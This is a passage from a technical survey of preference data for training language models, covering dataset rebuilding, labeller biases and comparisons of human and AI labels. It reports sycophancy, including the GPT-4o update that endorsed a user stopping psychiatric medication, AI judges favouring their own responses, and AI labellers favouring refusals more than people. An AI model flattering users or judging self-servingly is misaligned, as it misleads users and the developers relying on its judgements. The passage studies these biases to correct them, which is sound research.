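Djuhera and colleagues filtered more heavily. They combined UltraFeedback with four other datasets and mostly kept pairs where the prompt was clear and an independent reward model also scored the chosen response higher. Their first version did worse than Tulu 3's data on coding and instruction-following, so they added back some examples of those and related tasks. Filtering by prompt quality, task or reward alone was not enough, but the final mixture gave better average results than Tulu 3's data on all eight models they trained, despite being 30% smaller.

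### Rebuilding the dataset with newer models

Cleaning doesn't update the responses, which all come from models of 2023 or earlier. Even the chosen responses may now be worse than what the model being trained would write. This may be one reason Llama 3 gained more from its own responses in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompts but replaced the responses and the labeller. The team sampled responses from 30 open models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. A large Qwen 3 model scored the responses on the same four qualities without giving reasons, because reasoning made it overconfident and less accurate in the team's tests. The team then compared nine rules for choosing a pair of responses.

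Five of the rules use a reward model that predicts a score for each response along with a range of uncertainty. After every 64 prompts, the reward model trains on the new labels and improves its predictions. The rules use these predictions differently:

- InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.
- DTS and MaxMinLCB look for the best responses, so they often compare two strong ones.
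- DRTS draws a plausible score for each response from its range and picks the highest. It then draws again and picks the lowest.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap.

Suppose the predicted scores are 2.0 ± 0.3 for response A, 0.5 ± 0.2 for B and 0.8 ± 1.0 for C. The largest plausible gap is 2.3 − 0.3 = 2.0 between A and B, and 2.3 − (−0.2) = 2.5 between A and C. DeltaUCB therefore picks A and C, even though B has the lowest predicted score. The method favours pairs that are probably far apart while also testing responses whose scores are uncertain.

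The other four rules don't need predictions. One of them, DeltaQwen, doesn't need a labeller either, because it always treats the response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as better than the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version.

The table shows gains in percentage points over the starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The first four tests cover mathematics (GSM8K), instruction-following (IFEval), truthfulness and chat, and the average is of these four. For the last column, the team trained a separate reward model on each dataset.

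| Pairs | Responses judged per prompt | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| Random | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback rule (best of four against a random other) | 4 | 3.7 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best against worst | 30 | 2.2 | −1.6 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
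| DeltaQwen | 0 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 2 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13.7 | 28.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.8 points in the average and 2 points on RewardBench 2 as meaningful. By that standard, training on random pairs produced a slightly better policy than training on pairs chosen by UltraFeedback's rule, and an equally good reward model, with half as many responses to judge.

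Newer responses and a newer labeller barely changed the average gain on their own. With the old rule, the rebuilt dataset gave an average gain of 3.6 points, compared with 3.7 for the original pairs. It did better on AlpacaEval 2 but worse on instruction-following and truthfulness.

The size of the quality gap between the two responses mattered much more. The four rules that pair a strong response with a weak one gained 11 to 14 points, mostly on AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA. The rules that search for the best responses did worse than random selection, because two strong responses give DPO little to learn from. DeltaQwen produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model, perhaps because its responses always came from the same two models.

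The advantage for reward models is less certain. When the team repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the reward models gained an average of 27.7 and 28.2 points on RewardBench 2, about the same as the table's figure for random pairs. The policies still gained an average of 11.4 and 10.1 points. The training method also matters, since random pairs and UltraFeedback's rule did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, than with DPO itself, though only with large datasets.

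DPO trained a better policy on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB than on 60,000 random pairs. This approach needs fewer labels, but it still needs responses from all 30 models for each prompt it uses. It therefore makes most sense when labels cost more than responses, as expert labels do.

### Objections to GPT-4's labels

In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-4's accuracy limits the quality of UltraFeedback. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on the original RewardBench, while the best reward models exceed 95%. They add that GPT-4 favours its own responses and those of models trained to write like it (see the next section). OpenAI's terms of use can also restrict commercial use of the labels.

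The 86.0% is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to the same paper, RewardBench is no longer suitable for comparing the best reward models. The right and wrong answers to its mathematics questions are formatted differently, so a reward model can score well by recognising the format. That could exaggerate GPT-4's shortfall. But GPT-4 also decided which answers were right for some of the chat questions, which should have raised its score.

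Human labels don't clearly do better than AI labels on an independent check. Djuhera and colleagues used a separate reward model to score the pairs in UltraFeedback and in an earlier HelpSteer dataset with human labels. In both, the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. Training on UltraFeedback also gave better average results than training on HelpSteer for all eight models they tested. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 51.4% with UltraFeedback, 50.4% with HelpSteer and 50.1% before either. But the HelpSteer dataset was much smaller, and HelpSteer3's specialists labelled different data, so we can't tell from this result whether GPT-4's labels are better than the specialists' labels.

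Developers can avoid the commercial restriction by relabelling the responses with an open model, as Melikidze and colleagues did. Relying on a single labeller is a more lasting weakness. If GPT-4 misjudges a type of task, it can repeat the mistake throughout the dataset, with no other labels to check against. When Cui and colleagues had an expert check the answers to reasoning questions, the results were close to the students' verdicts, while GPT-4 had underrated their model.

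The labels also reflect the qualities that GPT-4 was told to score. *Helpful or Safe* re-scored 500 UltraFeedback pairs with three reward models. Two general ones agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but one that scores safety agreed only 45.2%, slightly less than chance. Many of the pairs may not involve safety, in which case the safety scores would mean little. But Cui and colleagues neither asked GPT-4 to score safety nor deliberately included conversations about it, so developers who want a model to handle harmful requests well need to add other preference data.

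## Biases in human and AI labels

A bias pushes many labels in the same direction, so collecting more labels does not remove it. Developers have to measure and correct each bias separately.

### Why more labels don't remove a bias

Suppose a labeller scores responses out of ten and overrates long ones by $b$ points on average. The labeller also makes random errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the random errors are independent, the average of $n$ scores for a long response has an expected squared error of

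$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Collecting more scores reduces only the second term. If $b$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 2, the typical error (the square root of this sum) is 2.2 points with one score, 1.1 with 16 and 1.02 with 100, and it never falls below 1.

Adding annotators can make a majority vote less accurate. In the earlier example, where 70% of annotators prefer a fluent but false answer, a majority vote of five is wrong 84% of the time, and a vote of 25 is wrong 98% of the time.

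Correcting one bias can also expose another. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight models on the hard part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the answer that looks better is actually worse. The models agreed with the human labels on 48.3% of pairs. Averaging over both answer orders to cancel position bias lowered agreement to 45.6%. Always picking the shorter answer would have been right on 79.9% of these pairs, so a preference for longer answers is usually wrong, while a choice based on position is right about half the time. Position bias had therefore been hiding some of the damage from length bias. Averaging both orders is still good practice, since it raised agreement on the other seven benchmarks.

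### How often AI labellers agree with people

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith had three models label 27,734 pairs of responses that people had already judged. The pairs came from PRISM, Community Alignment (a dataset of conversations about values) and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for one of two responses from anonymous models. The researchers left out prompts with an objectively correct answer.

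| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 70.0% | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| Average agreement with the other two models | 81.9% | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| Share of choices for the second response | 53.1% | 61.2% | 52.1% |

The models agree with one another much more than with people, which could mean that they share biases or just that they make fewer random errors than people. If all errors were independent, 82% agreement between models would mean that each model is right about 90% of the time. Their 70% agreement with people would then mean that human labels are right about 75% of the time, and two people would agree on about 63% of pairs.

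That is possible for subjective prompts, but it is lower than most published rates for human annotators. If two people would in fact agree on 73% of these pairs, as in InstructGPT, independent errors would limit agreement between the models to about 67%. The other 15 points would have to come from mistakes or preferences the models share. In that case, a second AI labeller would often repeat the first one's mistakes.

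Agreement was far lower on advice from Reddit. GPT-5.1 matched users' votes on academic and legal questions only about 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Reddit users gave high ratings to automated replies that pointed to outside resources, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. On academic questions, users tended to prefer short, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 favoured long, formal ones. The low agreement shows that an AI labeller can be a poor substitute for a particular community. It doesn't show that GPT-5.1 gives bad labels, because votes may also depend on things other than quality, such as how many people saw a comment.

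### Position

To measure position bias, researchers can shuffle the responses and count how often a labeller chooses the second one. In a test by Wedgwood and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response 61.2% of the time. The figure for people was almost exactly half, but the researchers reshuffled the pairs after people had judged them, so it would be about 50% even if the annotators had a strong position bias.

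Position bias can affect more labels than a model's rate of choosing the second response suggests. Suppose a model always picks the second response on a share $s$ of the pairs, whatever their content, and favours neither position on the rest. It will choose the second response at a rate of 0.5 + $s$/2, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 61.2% gives an $s$ of about 22%. The share is about 6% for GPT-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The true shares could be higher, because any pairs on which a model automatically picks the first response would offset some of those on which it automatically picks the second.

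Showing every pair in both orders avoids this problem. When Lee and colleagues did this with three sizes of PaLM 2, the smallest model chose the same position both times on 56% of pairs, the middle-sized model on 21% and the largest on 18%.

The evidence on people is less clear. The slight preference for second responses in HelpSteer2-Preference may exist only because stronger models wrote more of them. The separate helpfulness ratings offer some support for this explanation. Wang and colleagues report that the second response was rated higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%, a gap about as large as in the direct comparisons. But annotators saw both responses while rating them, so the order could have affected the ratings too.

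Averaging the labels from both orders of responses A and B works for AI labellers, but people may remember a pair they have just seen. With people, it is easier to randomise the order separately for each annotator. An annotator who favours the second response will then sometimes favour A and sometimes B. This turns the bias into random error, which more labels can average out.

### Length and formatting

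Longer responses often contain more information, so a preference for them isn't always a bias. Researchers therefore try to separate the effect of length from other differences between responses.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured how features of a response relate to its score, using 29,347 responses from PRISM that people had scored from 1 to 100. They compared responses to the same prompt and controlled for which model wrote each one, the order of display and 11 other features. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score 5.6 points higher, the largest difference for any feature, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings. Later in the conversations, when people compared two responses from the same model, the difference for length was 1.8 points.

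Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared human and AI preferences on the same 10,000 pairs from MultiPref. An AI model marked which response in each pair had more of a given trait, such as verbosity. The researchers then measured how well these marks predicted each labeller's choices:

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Here $\kappa$ is Cohen's kappa between the trait and the choices, and relevance is the share of pairs in which one response has more of the trait. If verbosity differs in 80% of pairs and has a kappa of 0.40 with the choices, its strength is 0.32. A negative strength means labellers tend to choose the response with less of the trait.

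| Trait of the response | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal language | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.27 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.32 |

All the labellers favoured long, heavily formatted responses, though experts had a weaker preference for length. GPT-4 Turbo was close to the non-experts on length, so replacing them with the model would have changed this bias little. Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo and the non-experts relied on simpler rules of thumb than the experts did. But random errors also lower kappa, so some of GPT-4 Turbo's higher kappa values may come from more consistent labelling rather than stronger preferences.

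These traits were chosen in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features without deciding beforehand what they should be. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe the difference between two responses using about four of 32 possible features. A language model put each feature into words. The researchers then estimated how the feature changed a response's chance of winning:

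$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma\,\Delta\ell)$$

Here $z$ is how much more of the feature A has than B, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are numbers fitted to the labels. Including $\Delta\ell$ keeps a feature from seeming to affect preferences merely because it makes responses longer. With only these features, the method achieved about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over chance.

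Movva and colleagues applied it to seven datasets, again leaving out prompts with objectively correct answers. In Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered that chance by 48 points. But annotators differed more on this feature than on any other, and an estimated 18% of them tended to prefer paragraphs. Letting users choose the format therefore makes more sense than training a model to use lists for everyone.

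The same kind of regression can correct for length. Suppose an AI labeller gives response A a 65% chance of being better, which is 0.62 in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). If A is 100 words longer and the fitted effect of 100 extra words is 0.40, subtracting that effect leaves 0.22, or a 55% chance. If the extra words contain useful information, the correction penalises real quality. Developers can reduce this risk by sampling pairs of similar length.

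With open-weight labellers, developers can also use the model's internal activations instead of its written verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict human labels from a judge's activations. On the hard LLMBar pairs, the probe was right 84.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the judges' own verdicts. Part of this gain came from learning that the shorter answer usually wins on that benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, accuracy was 68.6%. The probe helped most on benchmarks where length strongly predicted the human label. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where length didn't help predict the label, the probe did slightly worse than averaging the judge's output over both response orders.

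### The reasons annotators give

Annotators' written explanations seem to offer a simpler way to check whether style influenced their choices. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify 6,618 of these explanations. It labelled 77.5% as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% as discussing correctness and only 5.9% as mentioning stylistic qualities such as friendliness, humour or an authoritative manner. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidelines had kept annotators focused on substance.

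"Style" has a narrow meaning in that figure. Length and detail were a separate category, mentioned in 23.6% of the explanations, and structure was mentioned in 13.5%.

Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them. Chen and colleagues matched each of seven qualities to a measurable feature of the text, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. People who said they cared more about a quality did not, on average, give noticeably more weight to the matching feature. Their stated priorities also barely predicted how much they rewarded length, lists or the absence of refusals.

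However, people who ranked a quality highly did give higher scores to models that other participants considered strong on that quality. The priorities may have seemed meaningless because the text measures were poor. For example, the density of numbers and names hardly predicted whether people found a response factual, and length was a better predictor.

An annotator may therefore sincerely call a response "more informative" when it seemed so partly because it was long. In PRISM, the reasons people gave for a choice were closely related to how they rated the chosen response on the same quality, but only weakly related to its length or formatting. The low figure for style in HelpSteer2-Preference is good evidence of what annotators thought they were judging, but it does little to rule out an effect of style. HelpSteer2's annotators had detailed guidelines, unlike PRISM's participants, so length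 and style may have influenced them less. A better test than counting their reasons would be to measure how length and tone relate to their choices.

Specific comments are more useful than general priorities. Participants who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their scores. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that 60.4% of annotators' explanations matched at least one feature that distinguished the two responses, while 33.3% matched at least one of the randomly chosen features that didn't distinguish them. If developers want to know how long answers should be, they should ask about length directly.

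### Self-preference

The simplest measure of self-preference is how much more often a model chooses its own responses than people do. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. This gap may have causes other than self-preference. In about a quarter of the cases where only GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI response, one response complied with an inappropriate or harmful request and the other did not. Differences in how GPT-5.1 and people rate refusals could explain some of those choices.

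A strong model may also choose its own responses because they are better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both differences in quality and any recognisable writing style. They had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200, then rate their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than they gave the others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other models also rated its selections highly.

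The researchers separated these effects with a regression:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \times \text{own} + \text{judge} + \text{selector} + \text{selection}$$

The variable "own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The judge term accounts for how strict each judge is, the selector term for how well each model generally chooses, and the last term for the quality of each selection. The coefficient $\beta_S$ measures the self-preference that remains after these adjustments. It was 0.18 points across all ten judges, but almost exactly zero without the two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores. In a version that kept all ten and let self-preference vary between them, the average effect was not significant either, although the judges differed a good deal.

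The judges did change their scores when told who had made a selection. They scored the same selections about 0.43 points higher when these were labeled "your own selection" than when they were labeled "another language model", whether or not the label was true. In a second test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of ten but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

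These results don't rule out self-preference in ordinary preference data, because chat responses contain wording that a model might find familiar and lists of story elements don't. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the text and tried to hold quality constant instead. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 models' answers to 100 questions out of ten, then paired answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points. They compared how often a judge chose its own answer with a baseline from pairs that contained none of its answers. Some judges showed clear self-preference, and more capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones.

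It is hard to show that the paired answers were equally good. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, about twice the gap allowed within a pair. Three experts agreed with the method on 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases, which is reasonable, but some pairs may still have differed in quality. If a judge notices a difference that the scores don't reflect, the method may count a justified choice as self-preference.

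Chae and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about difficult questions. On the current evidence, simple comparisons of win rates exaggerate this bias, but some models may still favour their own writing.

The simplest way to reduce self-preference is to hide who wrote each response, including any signature or model name in the text. Developers can also use a labeller from a different model family, although its preferences may be similar. Yang and colleagues changed only the prompt, asking judges to compare responses on one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict. This reduced their measure of self-preference by 31.5% on average.

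### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken opinion or praising poor work. To test an AI labeller for it, researchers can ask for feedback on the same text with and without a note that the user wrote it. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used tests of this kind on five assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. They also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic response to a truthful one.

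Sycophancy is harder to see in the reasons annotators give. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators mentioned that a response agreed with the user or matched the user's style in only 1.4% of their explanations. But the prompts came from other people's conversations with ChatGPT, so the responses weren't flattering the annotators. In Community Alignment, where annotators started the conversations, Movva and colleagues found that an optimistic response with no criticism was 12 points more likely to win. Reddit voters, who mostly judge answers to other people's questions, preferred a critical stance. The two datasets differ in many other ways, but this pattern is consistent with people being easier to flatter in their own conversations.

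On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days, users reported that the model praised trivial messages, endorsed dangerous decisions and congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April because of this sycophancy.

In a post-mortem on 2 May, OpenAI blamed an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. The company also said that it had not tested adequately for sycophancy before the release and had dismissed concerns from its own testers.

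An example with invented scores shows how a second reward can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.3 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.86 to 0.66. If they have 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The order reverses once their weight passes 40%.

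Thumbs ratings are cheap to collect and come from real users, but they have weaknesses that ordinary preference labels can avoid. Users usually rate a response without seeing an alternative, so they may not realise that a more honest answer was possible. They are also the people the response flatters, and they may rate it before finding out whether the advice was good. Collecting millions more ratings would measure users' immediate approval more precisely but would not correct these weaknesses.

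One remedy for sycophancy is to have someone other than the user judge the response, with instructions to check its claims. To test an AI labeller for this bias, developers can change the opinion stated in the prompt and see whether its verdict on the same factual answer changes. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning models on synthetic examples of disagreement with users' false statements. The GPT-4o episode is a good reason to test for sycophancy separately before release, whatever the training method.

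### Confident tone

Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were. Findeis and colleagues found that Arena votes favored more confident statements (strength 0.10) almost as much as greater factual correctness (0.11), and disfavored acknowledging limitations or uncertainty (−0.05). These are correlations, and confident answers may also be correct more often.

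The preference for confidence depends on the dataset. The table shows related features that Movva and colleagues found in four datasets, with length held constant.

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
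| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Says that the answer depends on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 point, not significant |

PRISM's participants often discussed controversial subjects such as abortion and religion, where a firm opinion can seem one-sided. Responses that declined to express a view also lost more often, so participants didn't necessarily want the model to avoid these subjects.

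AI labellers may favour answers that express certainty more than people do. Wedgwood and colleagues identified a feature that contrasts concrete structures and measurable processes with flexibility and acceptance of uncertainty. All three models favoured the concrete side, while people favoured the flexible side. The feature combines several qualities, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. A better test would compare versions of the same answer with and without phrases such as "I'm not certain", for both correct and wrong answers.

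Clear guidelines should help. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference were told to check facts online, and to prefer a response that expresses uncertainty if nobody can answer the question definitively. But a rule that rewards every hedge leads to over-cautious answers, as seen in InstructGPT. The labeller needs to know whether the uncertainty is justified, which takes knowledge of the subject or time to check.

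### Refusals

A refusal can be right or wrong, depending on the request, so a labeller that always favours or always penalises refusals is biased. Movva and colleagues found that, in the Arena dataset, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature. In the pairs that showed this feature most strongly, one response usually gave a justified refusal of a toxic request and the other gave an unsafe answer. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer.

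In Anthropic's data, by contrast, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Anthropic had asked its annotators to identify harmful responses, while Arena's visitors voted for whichever response they liked. Developers who combine the two datasets therefore train the reward model on contradictory preferences about similar requests.

*Feedback Forensics* reports a strength of only −0.05 for refusals in Arena, which is weaker than the 31-point effect would suggest. Much of the difference arises because strength is low for any trait that rarely distinguishes two responses, even if the trait is decisive when it does. Developers who look only at averages over a whole dataset could therefore miss a serious bias in a small but important part of it.

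AI labellers generally favour refusals more than people do. In the test by Wedgwood and colleagues, complying with a harmful or inappropriate request gained a response about six points less from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than from people. Claude was the only judge to penalise responses that expressed a personal view without mentioning the limits of an AI system. Replacing Arena's voters with one of these models would probably produce a more cautious policy. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the refused requests were harmful.

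Movva and colleagues tried to correct the Arena labels by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature. They then trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its performance on other subjects did not change significantly. Guessing would score 25%, so the original labels had taught the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. The test measured only the reward model, so it doesn't show how much safer a chatbot trained with it would be.

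Swapping labels in this way replaces the voters' choices with the developers' safety policy. This is a reasonable decision for a company, but the company can no longer present those labels as what users prefer. Developers should read a sample of the pairs before swapping the labels, because some of the refusals may have been unnecessary.

The correction also changes which models appear best. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's ratings with the swapped labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of the 30 ranked models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. A model rated 50 points above another is expected to win 57% of their matches.

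## Models trained on human labels and on AI labels compared

A fair comparison of human and AI labels uses the same prompts, response pairs and training method for both. People who labelled none of the training data then judge the resulting models. Lee and colleagues came closest to this design, and a team at Stanford ran a similar experiment. Both experiments used small models from 2023. Other studies give less direct evidence because they change several things at once or rely on AI judges.

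### The same pairs with two sets of labels

Lee and colleagues started with pairs that people had already labelled: OpenAI's 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with more than 40,000 training comparisons for each. They then had the largest PaLM 2 model label the same pairs. They trained a reward model on each set of labels and used each reward model to train a policy based on the smallest PaLM 2 model.

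Human judges ranked the policies' summaries and helpful responses without ties. They rated harmlessness one response at a time, because many responses were equally safe.

| Comparison | Result | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI-labelled policy preferred to the SFT model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human-labelled policy preferred to the SFT model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI-labelled policy preferred to the human-labelled one | 50% | 47% |
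| Helpful dialogue: AI-labelled policy preferred to the SFT model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human-labelled policy preferred to the SFT model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI-labelled policy preferred to the human-labelled one | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses from the SFT model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless responses from the human-labelled policy | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses from the AI-labelled policy | 88% | 91% |

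Models trained on human labels and on AI labels performed equally well on summaries and helpful dialogue. For both, length explains more than half of the apparent improvement on summaries. The trained policies' summaries averaged just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the SFT model's. Lee and colleagues used a regression to estimate how often each policy would win if the lengths were equal.

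A result near 50% does not rule out a difference of a few points. The whole study used about 2,000 sets of responses, divided among many comparisons, and even a single comparison using all 2,000 would have a margin of error of about two points. The figures also vary between comparisons. The length-adjusted win rate of human-labelled training over the SFT model was 61% in the main comparison and 67% in another.

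The policies may also have had different faults. Lee and colleagues noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, while the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. But when people ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, there was no significant difference between the two policies.

The 12-point advantage for AI labels on harmlessness is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the AI-labelled policy was the better assistant, because a policy that refused every request would score 100%. The human labels were also a weak baseline, since Anthropic's annotators had few instructions and often disagreed with the company's researchers. Trained annotators with a clear safety policy might have produced better labels than either the AI or these annotators did.

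### Weaker labellers, direct scores and mixed labels

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels. Their accuracy was 74.2% compared with 79.3% on summaries, 67.8% compared with 76.0% on helpfulness, and 69.7% compared with 72.1% on harmlessness. Some gap is expected, because the held-out labels came from the same annotators as the human training labels. On harmlessness, the reward model trained on AI labels produced the safer policy despite its lower accuracy.

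Lee and colleagues also had the smallest PaLM 2 model label the summaries, so that the labeller was no larger than the policy. It agreed with people much less often than the largest PaLM 2 labeller did, and its labels depended far more on the order of the responses. People still preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 68% of the time. After adjusting for length, the figure was 59%, the same as with the largest labeller. Averaging each label over both orders probably helped, because labels based purely on position then have little effect on training.

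Better agreement did seem to matter in another test, which used one labeller with two different prompts. One prompt produced 78.0% agreement and the other 76.1%. People preferred the policy from the higher-agreement prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues caution that two policies are too few for a firm conclusion.

Direct scoring, in which the labeller rates each new response during training, did even better. With the small labeller, people preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. They also preferred its summaries 60% of the time to those of a policy trained with a reward model built from the same labeller's preferences. On helpful dialogue, the labeller was the same model that training started from, so the improvement did not depend on a stronger model's judgement.

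Lee and colleagues found no benefit from mixing the two kinds of label. They added AI-labelled pairs to the human-labelled summaries and trained one reward model on both. The resulting policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone, which was not a significant difference. They suggest trying other combinations, such as training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's responses. The next section covers mixtures that did help.

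### AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) is a simulator for comparing training methods without paying annotators each time. It has 13 simulated annotators, made from several OpenAI models and prompts, and reverses a quarter of their training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. The simulator ranked eleven systems in almost the same order as training and testing with people did. The rank correlation was 0.98 for all eleven systems and 0.94 for only those the team had trained itself.

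A simulator that ranks methods correctly may still produce poor labels for training. To test this, Dubois and colleagues trained policies from the same LLaMA 7B model on different labels. MTurk workers then compared the policies' responses with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model.

| Policy | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| PPO on labels from GPT-4 with a single prompt | 50% |
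| SFT model | 44% |
| PPO on labels from the noisy simulator | 43% |

GPT-4's labels produced about half as much improvement as human labels did, a worse result for AI labels than Lee and colleagues found. The five-point gap is only about two standard errors, so chance could explain much of it. The human labels also had an advantage because the same group of 16 workers labelled the training pairs and judged the results. The policy trained on human labels could therefore learn those workers' tastes, including a preference for longer answers.

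The better source of labels may also change during training. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run. Up to 50 people labelled each pair of movements, and a program labelled pairs according to a hand-written reward. After the first round of labels, the policies trained on human labels scored higher on all three tasks. By the end they scored lower, reaching 80% of the ideal score for walking compared with 91% for those trained on the program's labels.

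Metcalf and colleagues think people struggle to guide the policy once its movements all look close to the target. But the same reward was used to produce the program's labels and to measure success, which favours those labels. The program also always had access to the right answer, unlike a language model judging text.

### Labelling or imitation

A developer with access to a stronger model can train on that model's responses instead of using preference labels. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, using the same set of ShareGPT prompts for all training.

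- With AI feedback, a model first imitated GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts. It then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%.
- With imitation alone, it copied GPT-4's responses to all the prompts and had no preference training.

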